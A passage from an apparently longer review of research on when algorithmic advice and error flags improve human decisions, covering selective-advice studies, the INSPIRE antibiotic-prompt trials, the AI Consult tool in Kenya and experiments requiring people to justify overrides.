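Designers can train a second model to predict when advice will help, instead of sorting cases into groups by hand. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) used 250 people's 6,250 estimates of the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release. Their second model received the case description, an algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate, and learned to predict whether the algorithm's was closer to the truth. Training it requires a record of unaided decisions with known outcomes, but no information about how each person responds to advice.

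Noti and Chen then tested the filter on new cases with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. Among those who used the filter, the algorithm's estimate was better than the person's first estimate only 37.5% of the time. The filter correctly showed or withheld advice in 74.1% of cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these participants' final estimates scored 0.781, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate and 0.719 for people who never did. A filter given the outcomes in advance raised the score to 0.825, so a better filter could still improve estimates considerably.

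Participants were also more likely to follow selective advice, adopting the algorithm's exact estimate 73.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% when it appeared on every case. But people who saw advice at random moments adopted it almost as often (68.3%) and were less accurate than those who always saw it. Seeing advice less often seems to have made people more willing to follow it in general, which raises *b* as well as *a*, so showing less advice helps only if the advice appears at the right moments.

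Another benefit of the filter is that people can keep using knowledge the algorithm lacks. Participants who received no advice predicted zero risk in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped predicting it, while participants with the filter continued to do so.

The filter's training, however, had treated all errors alike. Participants who used the filter rated 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms as low-risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. But they rated only 23% of the other defendants as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. A court that mainly wanted to avoid missing defendants who would break their terms might prefer constant advice, despite its lower score.

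### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) demonstrate that help does not necessarily improve the decision in a difficult case. A simpler design that offers help whenever a case looks difficult can therefore offer it where it does not improve the decision. They define the value of showing information as the amount by which it reduces a person's expected error. For a flag, that amount is *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*. They prove that the best policy shows information only where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if the number of prompts is limited.

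Estimating the value of help directly requires decisions on similar cases made with and without it, where help was assigned at random. Giacchetta and colleagues had such data for emails that people classified as legitimate or fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% when they always saw a model's prediction. A policy that showed the prediction in uncertain cases never beat showing nothing. A policy based on estimated value reached about 81% accuracy when it could show predictions for up to 30% of emails.

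Two live studies with 545 people gave mixed results. In one, participants identified objects in noisy images and were right 80% of the time when the policy chose when to help, compared with 77% when they requested help themselves. In the other, which used emails, there was no clear difference. When the model's advice on an email arrived unasked, participants followed it 85% of the time, compared with 96% when they had requested it. Error flags always arrive unasked, so acceptance rates from a system where people request help may be too high to use for *a*.

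Giacchetta and colleagues' policy is designed for an average user. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes Modiste, a system that uses each person's answers to learn when to show them support. In tests with real participants answering exam-style questions, most did better with access to a language model, and in that case personalising usually did no better than the best fixed policy. Personalising helps more when people's strengths differ.

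### Predicting whether people will accept advice

Contradicting someone who won't change their mind takes time without improving the decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, therefore trained a system to estimate the chance that a user will accept advice that contradicts them. It needs the user's past decisions, their stated confidence in each one, and which contradicting advice they accepted. The system offers advice only if the estimated chance is at least 50%.

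That cutoff is too crude under the break-even rule. People in the worked example heed only 40% of justified flags, but the flags can still be well worth showing. A high acceptance rate isn't enough reason to flag either, because easily persuaded people also accept bad advice.

The same team's later system drops the fixed cutoff. In *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024), advice appears only if it lowers the expected loss, which includes a cost for each contradiction and separate costs for false positives and false negatives. This is the break-even rule in a more general form, with one simplification. At given levels of confidence, the system treats the user as equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. If that common chance is *r* and errors are equally serious, a flag pays only when

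$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2r}$$

The system would therefore never flag a decision it rates as more likely right than wrong, even for a user who is good at resisting mistaken flags.

Both versions were tested only with simulated users. In one heart-disease simulation from 2024, a doctor who was right 83% of the time worked with a conventional model that was right 78% of the time. Advising on every case made the results worse even when contradictions carried no penalty, whereas the selective system improved them or did no harm. In other simulations, the conventional model was more accurate than the person but could still reduce the overall value once contradictions carried a penalty. Real users might learn, tire or change their confidence in ways the simulations left out.

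### Designing advice around what people know

A system can also tailor its recommendations to the cases in which people need help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 participants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them. Sales and communications applicants were much harder to judge.

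An algorithm built to be as accurate as possible on its own recommended hiring everyone of personality type E. That was right for the type as a whole, but fewer than half of the type-E applicants for sales and communications were good. A second algorithm left the engineers out of its calculations and recommended against hiring type E. It was wrong about the type-E engineers, but participants could override those recommendations because they knew the role.

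Participants made the right choice 69.5% of the time unaided, 76.2% with the first algorithm and 81.6% with the second. The first algorithm alone would have been right 76% of the time. Two further versions withheld recommendations for some personality types and scored 78.8% and 80.1%, so withholding recommendations was not necessary for the best result.

McLaughlin and Spiess could build the second algorithm because they invented the applicants and knew exactly what participants knew. An employer would have to estimate how outcomes depend on both the model's data and the manager's private information. Users also have to understand what the algorithm leaves out. More than a third of the participants who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clearer among the rest.

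*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that the value of assistance depends on how far the person's information overlaps with the model's, and on whether the person judges that overlap correctly. A doctor who does not realise that the model used the same chart may mistake its prediction for independent evidence.

### Adjusting recommendations for partial adherence

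When decisions come in sequence, a good plan can do harm if people follow only part of it. Suppose a model's plan for a shop is to cut its stock today and reorder promptly next week. The plan saves £10,000 if the manager does both, but loses £30,000 if the manager cuts the stock and then reorders late, as usual. If the chance of a prompt reorder is 70%, cutting the stock loses £2,000 on average. The cut should be recommended only if that chance is above 75%.

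Grand-Clément and Pauphilet formalise this by describing what people actually do as a mixture of the algorithm's policy and their existing one:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

The adherence level, θ, runs from 0 for someone who never follows the algorithm to 1 for someone who always does. Their method looks for the recommendations that produce the best mixture, rather than the best results under full adherence. They prove that even rare departures can make a plan designed for full adherence arbitrarily worse than existing practice. The method needs an estimate of θ and a description of what people do by default, but extensions allow for uncertainty about both. They tested it in numerical experiments, not with users.

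Partial adherence matters less for a single yes-or-no decision. If people are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, a lower θ reduces the benefit of good advice but doesn't make it harmful. A lower θ changes which flags are worth showing only because each prompt is a burden. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible description, in which the action can differ from both the advice and the person's habit. For example, a driver told to accelerate at a certain rate may only come close to it.

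Sun and colleagues tested a simpler adjustment with real warehouse workers, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. An Alibaba algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for whether items could be folded or squeezed. The researchers predicted which recommendations workers had more than a 50% chance of overruling, and changed those. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The workers' overrides had revealed a fault in the recommendations, and correcting it removed many disagreements without anyone having to justify them.

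### What people make of silence

Systems that advise on only some decisions also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. Some people received an AI's advice on every decision. For others, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers picked these two at random, although participants had read that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial.

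On the last two decisions, people who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted 53.3% of the advice if the AI had sometimes given none, and 38.2% if it had always given advice. They also found the selective AI less mentally tiring. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower with the selective AI (68.1% versus 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. The benefit depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers had been.

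Among the self-rated experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than increased it. When their first answer was wrong, both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first silence, but afterwards the selective group accepted it 67% of the time and the group that received constant advice 41%. The AI never gave bad advice in this experiment, so the results are evidence about *a* but not about whether people would also accept more mistaken flags.

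Leaving a decision unflagged can also mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Some worked alone, some saw every AI prediction, and some saw a version that withheld predictions likely to do harm. Withholding these predictions reduced the overall harm from following incorrect AI predictions, but it increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, adding some deliberate mistakes for realism, but a system in real use would not have those diagnoses. Clinicians may have missed more conditions because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. People who are used to error flags could likewise assume that an unflagged decision is correct, when the model's confidence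 may have been too low to trigger a flag.

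## What trials of flagging clinicians' decisions found

Four large randomised trials have tested the antibiotic prompt for hospital doctors, covering pneumonia, urinary, skin and abdominal infections. They are known as the INSPIRE trials, for Intelligent Stewardship Prompts to Improve Real-time Empiric Antibiotic Selection. "Empiric" treatment is what patients receive in the first days, before laboratory tests identify the bacteria. All four trials ran in hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the US. In each trial, hospitals with the prompt reduced their use of extended-spectrum, or broad, antibiotics compared with hospitals without it.

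### How the INSPIRE prompt works

The process has four steps:

1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and records which infection it is for.
2. The software checks whether the drug is on a list of broad antibiotics, whether the patient is outside intensive care, and whether the admission began within the past 72 hours.
3. If so, it estimates the patient's risk of infection with the bacteria that this drug targets. An order for cefepime produces an estimate for *Pseudomonas*, and an order for vancomycin produces one for MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus*.
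4. If the risk is below 10%, the prompt appears, and the doctor can switch to the standard drug with one click.

An expert panel recommended the 10% threshold, and few patients exceed it. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues report in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* that the algorithm classed more than 98% of abdominal patients as low-risk. The researchers tested over 60 variables, but hardly any could push a patient over the threshold. For MRSA and *Pseudomonas*, a patient needed both recent abdominal surgery and an earlier infection or test showing the same bacteria. The prompt is therefore close to a general rule against starting with a broad drug. The patient-specific number may still matter, because a doctor may find "this patient's risk is low" more convincing than "most patients' risk is low".

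### Which trials required a reason

The lead investigator's slides confirm Healio's report that doctors in the abdominal trial had to give a reason for an override. The slides, Gohil (2024), in *INSPIRE Abdominal Infection Trial*, show a second screen with five options:

- the patient has an allergy
- the patient needs intensive care for the infection
- a test during this admission or at an outside hospital has found resistant bacteria
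- the patient has neutropenia, a shortage of infection-fighting white blood cells
- other

The skin trial used the same screen, according to Gohil (2024), in *INSPIRE Skin & Soft Tissue Infection Trial*.

The papers on the pneumonia and urinary infection trials state only that doctors could override the recommendation. Both mention that doctors had to document a reason for every antibiotic order, but that reason was the infection being treated, not a justification for departing from the recommendation. The comparison hospitals had the same requirement. So two of the trials definitely included a request to justify overrides, and the others may or may not have.

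The options on the screen cover different kinds of disagreement. A positive test from an outside hospital is private information, because the model used only HCA's own records. An allergy doesn't change the risk estimate, but it is a reason not to give the recommended drug. A patient who needs intensive care may have the same risk of resistant bacteria as anyone else, but a mistake would be more dangerous. A log of these reasons would therefore mix evidence that the model had missed something with evidence that its recommendation did not suit the patient.

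### The pneumonia trial

Gohil and colleagues matched 59 hospitals into pairs and randomised within the pairs. In 29 hospitals, doctors received the prompt along with extra education and feedback. The other 30 continued with routine efforts to limit antibiotic use. The trial included 96,451 patients and compared an 18-month baseline with a 15-month intervention period that ended in June 2020.

The main outcome was days of broad antibiotic therapy during the first three days in hospital, with each drug counted separately. A patient who received two broad drugs on each of the three days contributed six days of therapy. Per 1,000 patient-days, use fell from 613.9 to 428.5 in the prompt hospitals and from 633.0 to 615.2 in the others. Dividing one change by the other removes the trend that affected both groups:

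$$\frac{428.5/613.9}{615.2/633.0} \approx \frac{0.70}{0.97} \approx 0.72$$

The trial's full statistical model estimated a 28.4% reduction (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%). The share of patients who received any broad antibiotic fell from 50.0% to 38.1% in the prompt hospitals and from 51.5% to 50.1% in the others.

Patients in the prompt hospitals did not fare measurably worse. During the intervention period, 6.7% moved to intensive care, compared with 6.9% in the routine hospitals. The average time before transfer was 7.1 days in the prompt hospitals and 6.5 in the routine hospitals, and the average stay was 7.1 days and 6.8 days. Neither difference was statistically significant. If doctors in the prompt hospitals had been giving too many patients a drug that was too weak, they should have had to switch to a stronger one more often. They did so for 10.8% of patients, compared with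 11.9% in the routine hospitals.

### The other three trials

Other trials had results similar to those of the pneumonia trial. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, ran the urinary trial in the same 59 hospitals at the same time as the pneumonia trial. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue*, by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, describes the skin trial, which ran alongside the abdominal trial. The skin and abdominal trials randomised 92 hospitals and compared 2023 with 2019.

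| Infection | Fall in early broad antibiotic use | Low-risk patients who later tested positive for resistant bacteria | Broad drug as first choice, prompt vs routine hospitals | Switched after seeing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 28% | under 2% | 26.1% vs 35.5% | 12.5% (591 of 4,718) |
| **Urinary** | 17% | under 6% | 13.3% vs 18.8% | 10.3% (267 of 2,592) |
| **Skin** | 28% | under 3% | 31.4% vs 40.9% | 9.5% (657 of 6,886) |
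| **Abdominal** | 35% | under 2% | no separate figure | 12.2% (1,255 of 10,256) |

The 31.4% in the skin paper does not match the patient count printed beside it, so it is less certain than the other percentages. The abdominal paper's figures for first choices are identical to its figures for patients who received a broad drug at any point in the first three days, so readers can't use them to separate what doctors chose first from what they changed later.

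In the table, doctors did not switch more often in the two trials that definitely required a reason (9.5% and 12.2%) than in the other two (10.3% and 12.5%). This is weak evidence about the effect of requiring a reason, because the trials covered different infections and years, and the earlier ones may have used a similar screen. No INSPIRE trial compared the prompt with and without a request for a reason.

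The evidence on safety is also less complete in the later trials. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a hazard ratio of up to 1.1 for time to intensive-care transfer, meaning a transfer rate up to 10% higher with the prompts. The abdominal trial's estimate was 1.10, with a 90% interval from 0.99 to 1.23. Gohil and colleagues call that result indeterminate because the interval extends past the limit. The skin trial's estimate was 1.14, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.31. Its paper correctly reports no evidence of inferiority, but the result does not rule out the increase that the researchers wanted to exclude. The raw percentages are more reassuring. In the abdominal trial, 3.4% of patients in the prompt hospitals moved to intensive care, compared with 3.6% in the routine hospitals. In the skin trial, 3.0% of patients in both groups did.

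### Later in the hospital stay

The prompt operated only during the first three days, but doctors mostly did not wait until it ended to prescribe the broad drugs. A follow-up analysis covered 413,901 patients from the four trials who stayed at least three days. According to CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, broad antibiotic use after the third day was 22% lower for pneumonia, 11% lower for urinary infections and 23% lower for both skin and abdominal infections, and between 65% and 84% of the early reductions lasted for the rest of the stay.

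Inertia may largely explain the result. Before the trials, doctors had started 79% to 94% of broad antibiotics within the first three days of a patient's stay, and if they don't start a drug, no one has to decide to stop it. This suggests that it is useful to prompt people at the first decision in a series. However, the result concerns individual patients' stays, so it doesn't show that doctors would keep prescribing differently for years or after a hospital removed the prompt.

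### Most of the change came before any prompt appeared

In the pneumonia trial, doctors saw the prompt for 4,718 patients and switched only 591 of them (12.5%) to a standard drug. This acceptance rate understates how well the prompt worked.

The larger difference was in what doctors ordered first. They started 26.1% of pneumonia patients on a broad drug in the prompt hospitals and 35.5% in the routine hospitals. At the routine hospitals' rate, about 2,150 more of the prompt hospitals' 22,782 patients would have started on a broad drug. Adding the 591 switches gives a total difference of about 2,740 patients, so nearly four-fifths of it arose before any prompt appeared.

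That share is approximate because the prompt hospitals already used slightly fewer broad drugs before the trial. Subtracting that entire gap of 1.5 percentage points still leaves about three-quarters. In the urinary trial, the earlier gap was 3.6 points, and subtracting it leaves about two-thirds. The lead investigator told CIDRAP that first choices had shifted, so "the prompt had to fire less".

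The acceptance rate can fall even as the flag's effect grows. Suppose doctors place 1,000 flagged orders a month, 600 from habit and 400 from firm conviction. They switch half of the habitual orders and a tenth of the firm ones, so they accept 34% of the recommendations and 660 broad orders stand. A year later, the habitual prescribers have learned to start with the standard drug. Only the 400 firm orders still trigger a flag, and doctors switch 40 of them. The acceptance rate has dropped to 10%, but the number of broad orders that stand has also dropped, from 660 to 360.

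The same drop could also mean that doctors had stopped reading the prompt. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a count of all broad prescriptions.

### Why doctors' first choices changed

Gohil and colleagues suggest that doctors may have learned from the prompt. Someone who has seen several estimates below 10% may conclude that resistant infections are rarer than they had thought. The recorded estimate may also have eased doctors' worries about being sued if a resistant infection later appeared. If they are right, the prompt worked partly by making it less risky for a doctor to follow the recommendation, rather than by making it more burdensome to depart from it.

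Doctors may also have ordered standard drugs to avoid the prompt. In the abdominal and skin trials, they had to get through an extra screen to keep a broad drug, but not if they ordered a standard drug from the start. That choice could save a doctor time without teaching them anything about resistance.

Doctors could also have avoided the prompt by entering a different infection. To allow for this, the researchers identified patients from the diagnosis codes on their final records instead of from what the doctor had entered, so these orders would still be included in the prompt hospitals' results. They also checked how often doctors entered the expected infection, which widespread evasion would have lowered. For patients with a final diagnosis of pneumonia, doctors recorded pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic 80.0% of the time in the prompt hospitals and 80.4% in the others. The urinary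 and skin trials showed similarly small differences. In the abdominal trial, doctors in the prompt hospitals recorded the expected infection slightly more often (54.4% against 52.0%).

A third explanation is the additional support that the prompt hospitals received. Both groups of hospitals received educational material and coaching calls, but the prompt hospitals had the calls monthly instead of quarterly. They also had site visits, webinars and information about local rates of resistance. Local teams received reports on individual doctors' prescribing, which they could use to give feedback. A doctor who expects a colleague to look at those reports has a reason to avoid broad-spectrum drugs even without a prompt.

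Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects, but they think the prompt played a prominent part. They reason that use fell within three months of the start of the phase-in period, and education and feedback usually take longer to work. This is plausible but not decisive. The site visits and webinars were most intensive during the same months, and education tied to a new prompt may work faster than education alone. Separating the effects would take a trial in which some hospitals received the education and feedback without the prompt.

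The programme in the skin trial may also have affected decisions it did not flag. Use of vancomycin, which covers MRSA, fell by about 10%, but it is unclear whether doctors saw a prompt for it. Gohil and colleagues describe a vancomycin check in the paper, but Gohil's slides list the drug among those left out, because guidelines support covering MRSA in infections that produce pus and because MRSA was common locally. If the slides are right, doctors cut back on vancomycin without being prompted. That might have been a welcome side effect, since many patients given vancomycin did not need it. It could equally be an early sign of uniform deterrence, with doctors growing wary of strong antibiotics in general, including where guidelines support them.

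### Whether doctors kept the right departures

The trials do not directly test whether the prompt had a selective effect. They compare whole hospitals, and the published results do not show how many of the 591 pneumonia patients who were switched, or of the 4,127 who stayed on a broad drug, turned out to have resistant bacteria.

Patients' outcomes can't settle the question either, because so few patients were at risk. If 2% of the roughly 2,740 pneumonia patients who avoided a broad drug had resistant bacteria, about 55 people were at risk. Roughly 1,500 patients in the hospitals that used the prompt were transferred to intensive care during the same period. If half of the 55 had also been transferred, the transfer rate would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points, far too little for the trial to detect.

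However, the programme's flags were so rarely wrong that it could do more good than harm even if doctors gave way to them at random. If 98% of the flagged orders were unnecessary, the break-even rule implies that this would hold unless a missed resistant infection was at least about 49 times as harmful as an unneeded broad-spectrum antibiotic. At 94%, the lower bound for urinary infections, the threshold is about 16 times.

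Both percentages probably make the prompt look better than it was. They describe all low-risk patients, but the prompt appeared only for those whose doctor had ordered a broad drug, and some of those doctors had seen a reason to worry. Some patients also had no laboratory culture, so nobody could find resistant bacteria in them. On the other hand, bacteria found in a culture do not always cause the infection, which would make the true share of unnecessary orders higher.

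The training in the abdominal trial did at least encourage doctors to use the estimate selectively. They learned that it relied on the hospital's electronic records and that they should consider anything they knew from elsewhere. Such an instruction is easy to add, and it makes clear which departures from the estimate the designers want.

### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool for primary-care clinics in Nairobi, covers almost the whole visit, whereas INSPIRE flags a single kind of order. A language model checks what the clinician has entered and flags possible errors in the notes, diagnosis or treatment, with the most serious warnings in red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Independent physicians rated the care from the records. Clinicians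 who had AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This measure has an advantage over counting prescriptions because raters can mark down clinicians who follow bad warnings as well as those who ignore good ones, so the fall in errors is a net improvement. But the fall does not show that clinicians could tell good warnings from bad ones, since agreeing with the model more often can also reduce errors. Ratings based on records have a further weakness here because the tool also comments on the notes. A clinician who writes fuller notes after a warning may look more competent to the rater without having treated the patient any differently.

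In a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in one group and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a difference in treatment failure. Raters again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI Consult.

These results are compatible. At those rates, only about 200 patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Many primary-care patients also recover even if their treatment plan is imperfect. The trial doesn't show whether better plans helped some patients without changing the total by much, or whether the improvements that raters noticed didn't matter to patients' health.

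### Comparing the two programmes

INSPIRE's model predicts one event, an infection with particular resistant bacteria, and a laboratory culture can later show whether the prediction was right. The researchers could therefore measure, before anyone decided to interrupt doctors, how often low-risk patients had resistant bacteria. AI Consult's model evaluates many different decisions, some of which have no single correct answer. Estimating how often its warnings are right requires expert review, and their accuracy may differ between, say, missing tests and wrong doses.

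The INSPIRE flag works in only one direction, so its designers had to defend only one kind of recommendation. AI Consult can catch many more kinds of error, but it can also be wrong in many more ways, and a harmful type of warning could go unnoticed in its overall results.

The studies also measured different outcomes, so INSPIRE's 28% fall in prescribing and AI Consult's 16% fall in diagnostic errors don't show which programme worked better. INSPIRE counted days of broad antibiotics, the behaviour its prompt was meant to change, and used patients' health mainly as a safety check. Its large effect shows that doctors prescribed differently, but the case that this was an improvement depends on separate evidence that most of the avoided drugs were unnecessary. AI Consult's studies measured the quality of decisions and then patients' health, which are closer to what a clinic cares about but harder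 to change.

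## What happens when people must give a reason

None of the INSPIRE trials compared a prompt that requires a reason with one that doesn't, but an older forecasting experiment came close. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, looked at series of figures that usually follow a regular pattern but are sometimes disturbed by foreseeable special events, such as sales promotions. The statistical forecast captures the pattern, and the forecaster has private information about the event.

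Earlier research had found that people use statistical forecasts badly in this situation. They change reliable forecasts that need no change, and when a change is needed, they ignore the statistical forecast instead of starting from it. Goodwin tested three remedies:

- The statistical forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
- The forecaster had to record a reason for changing it.
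- The forecaster entered an adjustment, such as "add 50", instead of a new forecast.

Requiring people to request a change to the statistical forecast and requiring them to give a reason for changing it both led them to use the forecasts better and improved accuracy. Having people enter adjustments was less successful.

People who had to request a change without explaining it still improved, so some of the benefit of asking for a reason may come from the extra step rather than the reason. Someone who makes small changes to a number out of habit may leave it alone if changing it takes a deliberate act. In the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, small adjustments made little difference or did harm, so discouraging idle ones would do little harm. A designer could start by asking "Do you want to change this?", which takes a second to answer, and ask for a reason only if the reasons improve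 decisions further or provide a record that somebody will use.

The gain in accuracy doesn't prove that having to give a reason discouraged harmful departures more than helpful ones. Accuracy could also have risen if the requirement discouraged both equally. The forecasters would then have used less of what they knew about special events, but the gains elsewhere could have outweighed that loss.

Goodwin reviews other attempts to restrain forecasters in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field. In one experiment, neither guidance on when to adjust a forecast nor a rule preventing small adjustments helped. People who were set on changing a forecast may have made a bigger change instead. In another experiment, explaining the rationale of the statistical forecast improved people's adjustments when the series had a simple pattern. Here the system, rather than the person, supplied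 the reason, and the person evaluated it.

Forecasting textbooks recommend asking for written reasons when people change a statistical forecast. According to OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, having to document and justify a change makes it harder to override the forecast and guards against unnecessary changes. The requirement also makes necessary changes harder.

### Accountable justification in antibiotic prescribing

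The best-tested request for a reason comes from outpatient clinics, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause the vast majority of these infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Education and feedback had generally reduced such prescribing by only about 10%. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) suspected that most doctors already knew the guidelines, so they designed a prompt called "accountable justification" to target motivation instead.

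The prompt appears when a doctor enters one of these diagnoses and orders an antibiotic. It summarises the guideline and asks a doctor who still wants to prescribe to "please check the box and write your reason for doing so", without offering a menu of reasons. It also tells the doctor that the text will go into the patient's record, where colleagues can read it. A doctor who writes nothing can still prescribe, but the record will then contain the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the doctor cancels the order, the prompt adds nothing to the record.

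The designers also kept the alert from appearing for patients with certain chronic conditions, such as heart failure, because the guidelines were less likely to apply to them. Doctors treating these patients therefore did not have to type out an obvious good reason for departing from the guidelines.

The first trial found no effect. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, half of whom received the justification prompt. The trial also tested a list of alternative treatments and a regular email comparing each clinician with the lowest prescribers, and some clinicians received more than one intervention. Over the year, antibiotic prescribing for the targeted infections fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% overall, from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians with the prompt, and from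 29.4% to 5.9% among those without it. After adjustment for earlier prescribing and the other interventions, the odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29.

That interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds. By the end, clinicians were prescribing so rarely that the comparison rested on 46 antibiotic prescriptions. All the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. They also worked in the same clinic, so those with the prompt could have influenced those without it. The result is a poor guide to whether the prompt works, but it does show why a control group was needed, because anyone comparing only prescribing before and after would have wrongly credited the prompt with a fall of nearly 80%.

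The full trial assigned whole practices to the interventions, which made it harder for clinicians in different groups to influence each other. It lasted 18 months and included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly more with accountable justification and with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives.

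### After the prompts stopped

The researchers then ended all the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year. The percentages are how often clinicians prescribed an antibiotic at visits for the targeted infections, adjusted for the other interventions they had received.

| | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| **Accountable justification** | 6.1% | 10.2% |
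| **Suggested alternatives** | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| **Peer comparison** | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the accountable justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. This was partly because the control group kept improving, but mostly because clinicians who had used the prompt went back to prescribing antibiotics. After a year, only the peer-comparison group still had a significantly lower prescribing rate than the control group.

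The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears from their screens, whereas the comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. Given the relapse, writing reasons probably taught clinicians little that lasted. The prompt may have worked through effort and exposure, which both ended when it was removed, but it may also have been a simple reminder. A busy doctor may agree with the guideline whenever it appears and forget it otherwise, in which case the prompt helped the doctor do what they already thought right.

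Either way, an organisation that wants the effect to last will probably have to keep using the prompt, which takes staff time. The relapse also suggests that the changed first choices in the INSPIRE trials might not last if that prompt were removed.

### The same device with older patients

A later trial used the prompt to discourage unnecessary tests. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 primary-care practices with 371 clinicians. For 18 months, half the practices received alerts about three kinds of care:

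- PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over
- urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over
- blood-sugar treatment that is too aggressive in people with diabetes aged 75 or over

Clinicians who went ahead with either type of test had to write a justification or have "No justification given" inserted in the patient's chart. The diabetes alert did not require one. All the clinicians, including those in the control practices, received a short course on the three topics.

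HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* reports that the PSA alert began, "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends". It described the harms of testing and warned clinicians that if they gave no justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". Another message said that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered the test for such patients.

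PSA testing in the alert group fell by 8.7 per 100 eligible men a year relative to the control practices. Most of that difference came from the control group, where the rate rose from 28.2 to 32.4 per 100. The alert group's rate fell from 32.0 to 28.5, but the adjusted rate hardly changed, so the alerts seem mainly to have prevented an increase.

The urine-test result is harder to interpret because asking for a reason could change the measure. Persell and colleagues counted the share of tested women whose records contained no specific reason for the test. That share fell by 5.5 points more in the alert group than in the control group. But clinicians could lower it either by ordering fewer pointless tests or by recording symptoms they would previously have left out. The researchers acknowledge that the main result shows better documentation and not necessarily less testing. Clinicians did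 order somewhat fewer urinalyses overall, with a difference of 1.0 per 100 women, so the improvement probably did not come entirely from better documentation. The same problem can arise whenever success is measured from the records in which people write their reasons.

Overtreatment of diabetes, which no one had to justify, fell by only 1.4 per 100 patients. The larger effects on testing may not be due to the justification, because leaving out a test is easier than changing the medication of a patient whose blood sugar looks well controlled, and the trial had no version of the test alerts without a justification. Persell and colleagues cite two studies of simpler alerts with conflicting results. In one, a trial of alerts for five guidelines, including PSA screening, clinicians were not asked for reasons and overuse did not fall significantly. The other, which was not randomised, found that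 a simple recommendation against PSA screening reduced testing at a veterans' health system in Los Angeles.

The diabetes alert also produced a small sign of overcorrection. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, poor control later became more common in the alert group, by about one patient in 200. The trial couldn't make an equivalent check for PSA tests, because any harm from missed cancers would take many years to appear. It also counted every PSA test as overuse, even for men with symptoms, so it can't show whether clinicians stopped routine screening but still ordered tests when there was a good reason.

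HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effects only partly lasted after the alerts ended. Over the next year, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had used the alerts but not in the others. The diabetes difference disappeared, but the urine-test difference lasted. Clinicians may have permanently changed their testing habits, or they may have got used to recording a symptom with each urine test, which would keep the measured rate low however many tests they ordered.

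### What carries over to model predictions

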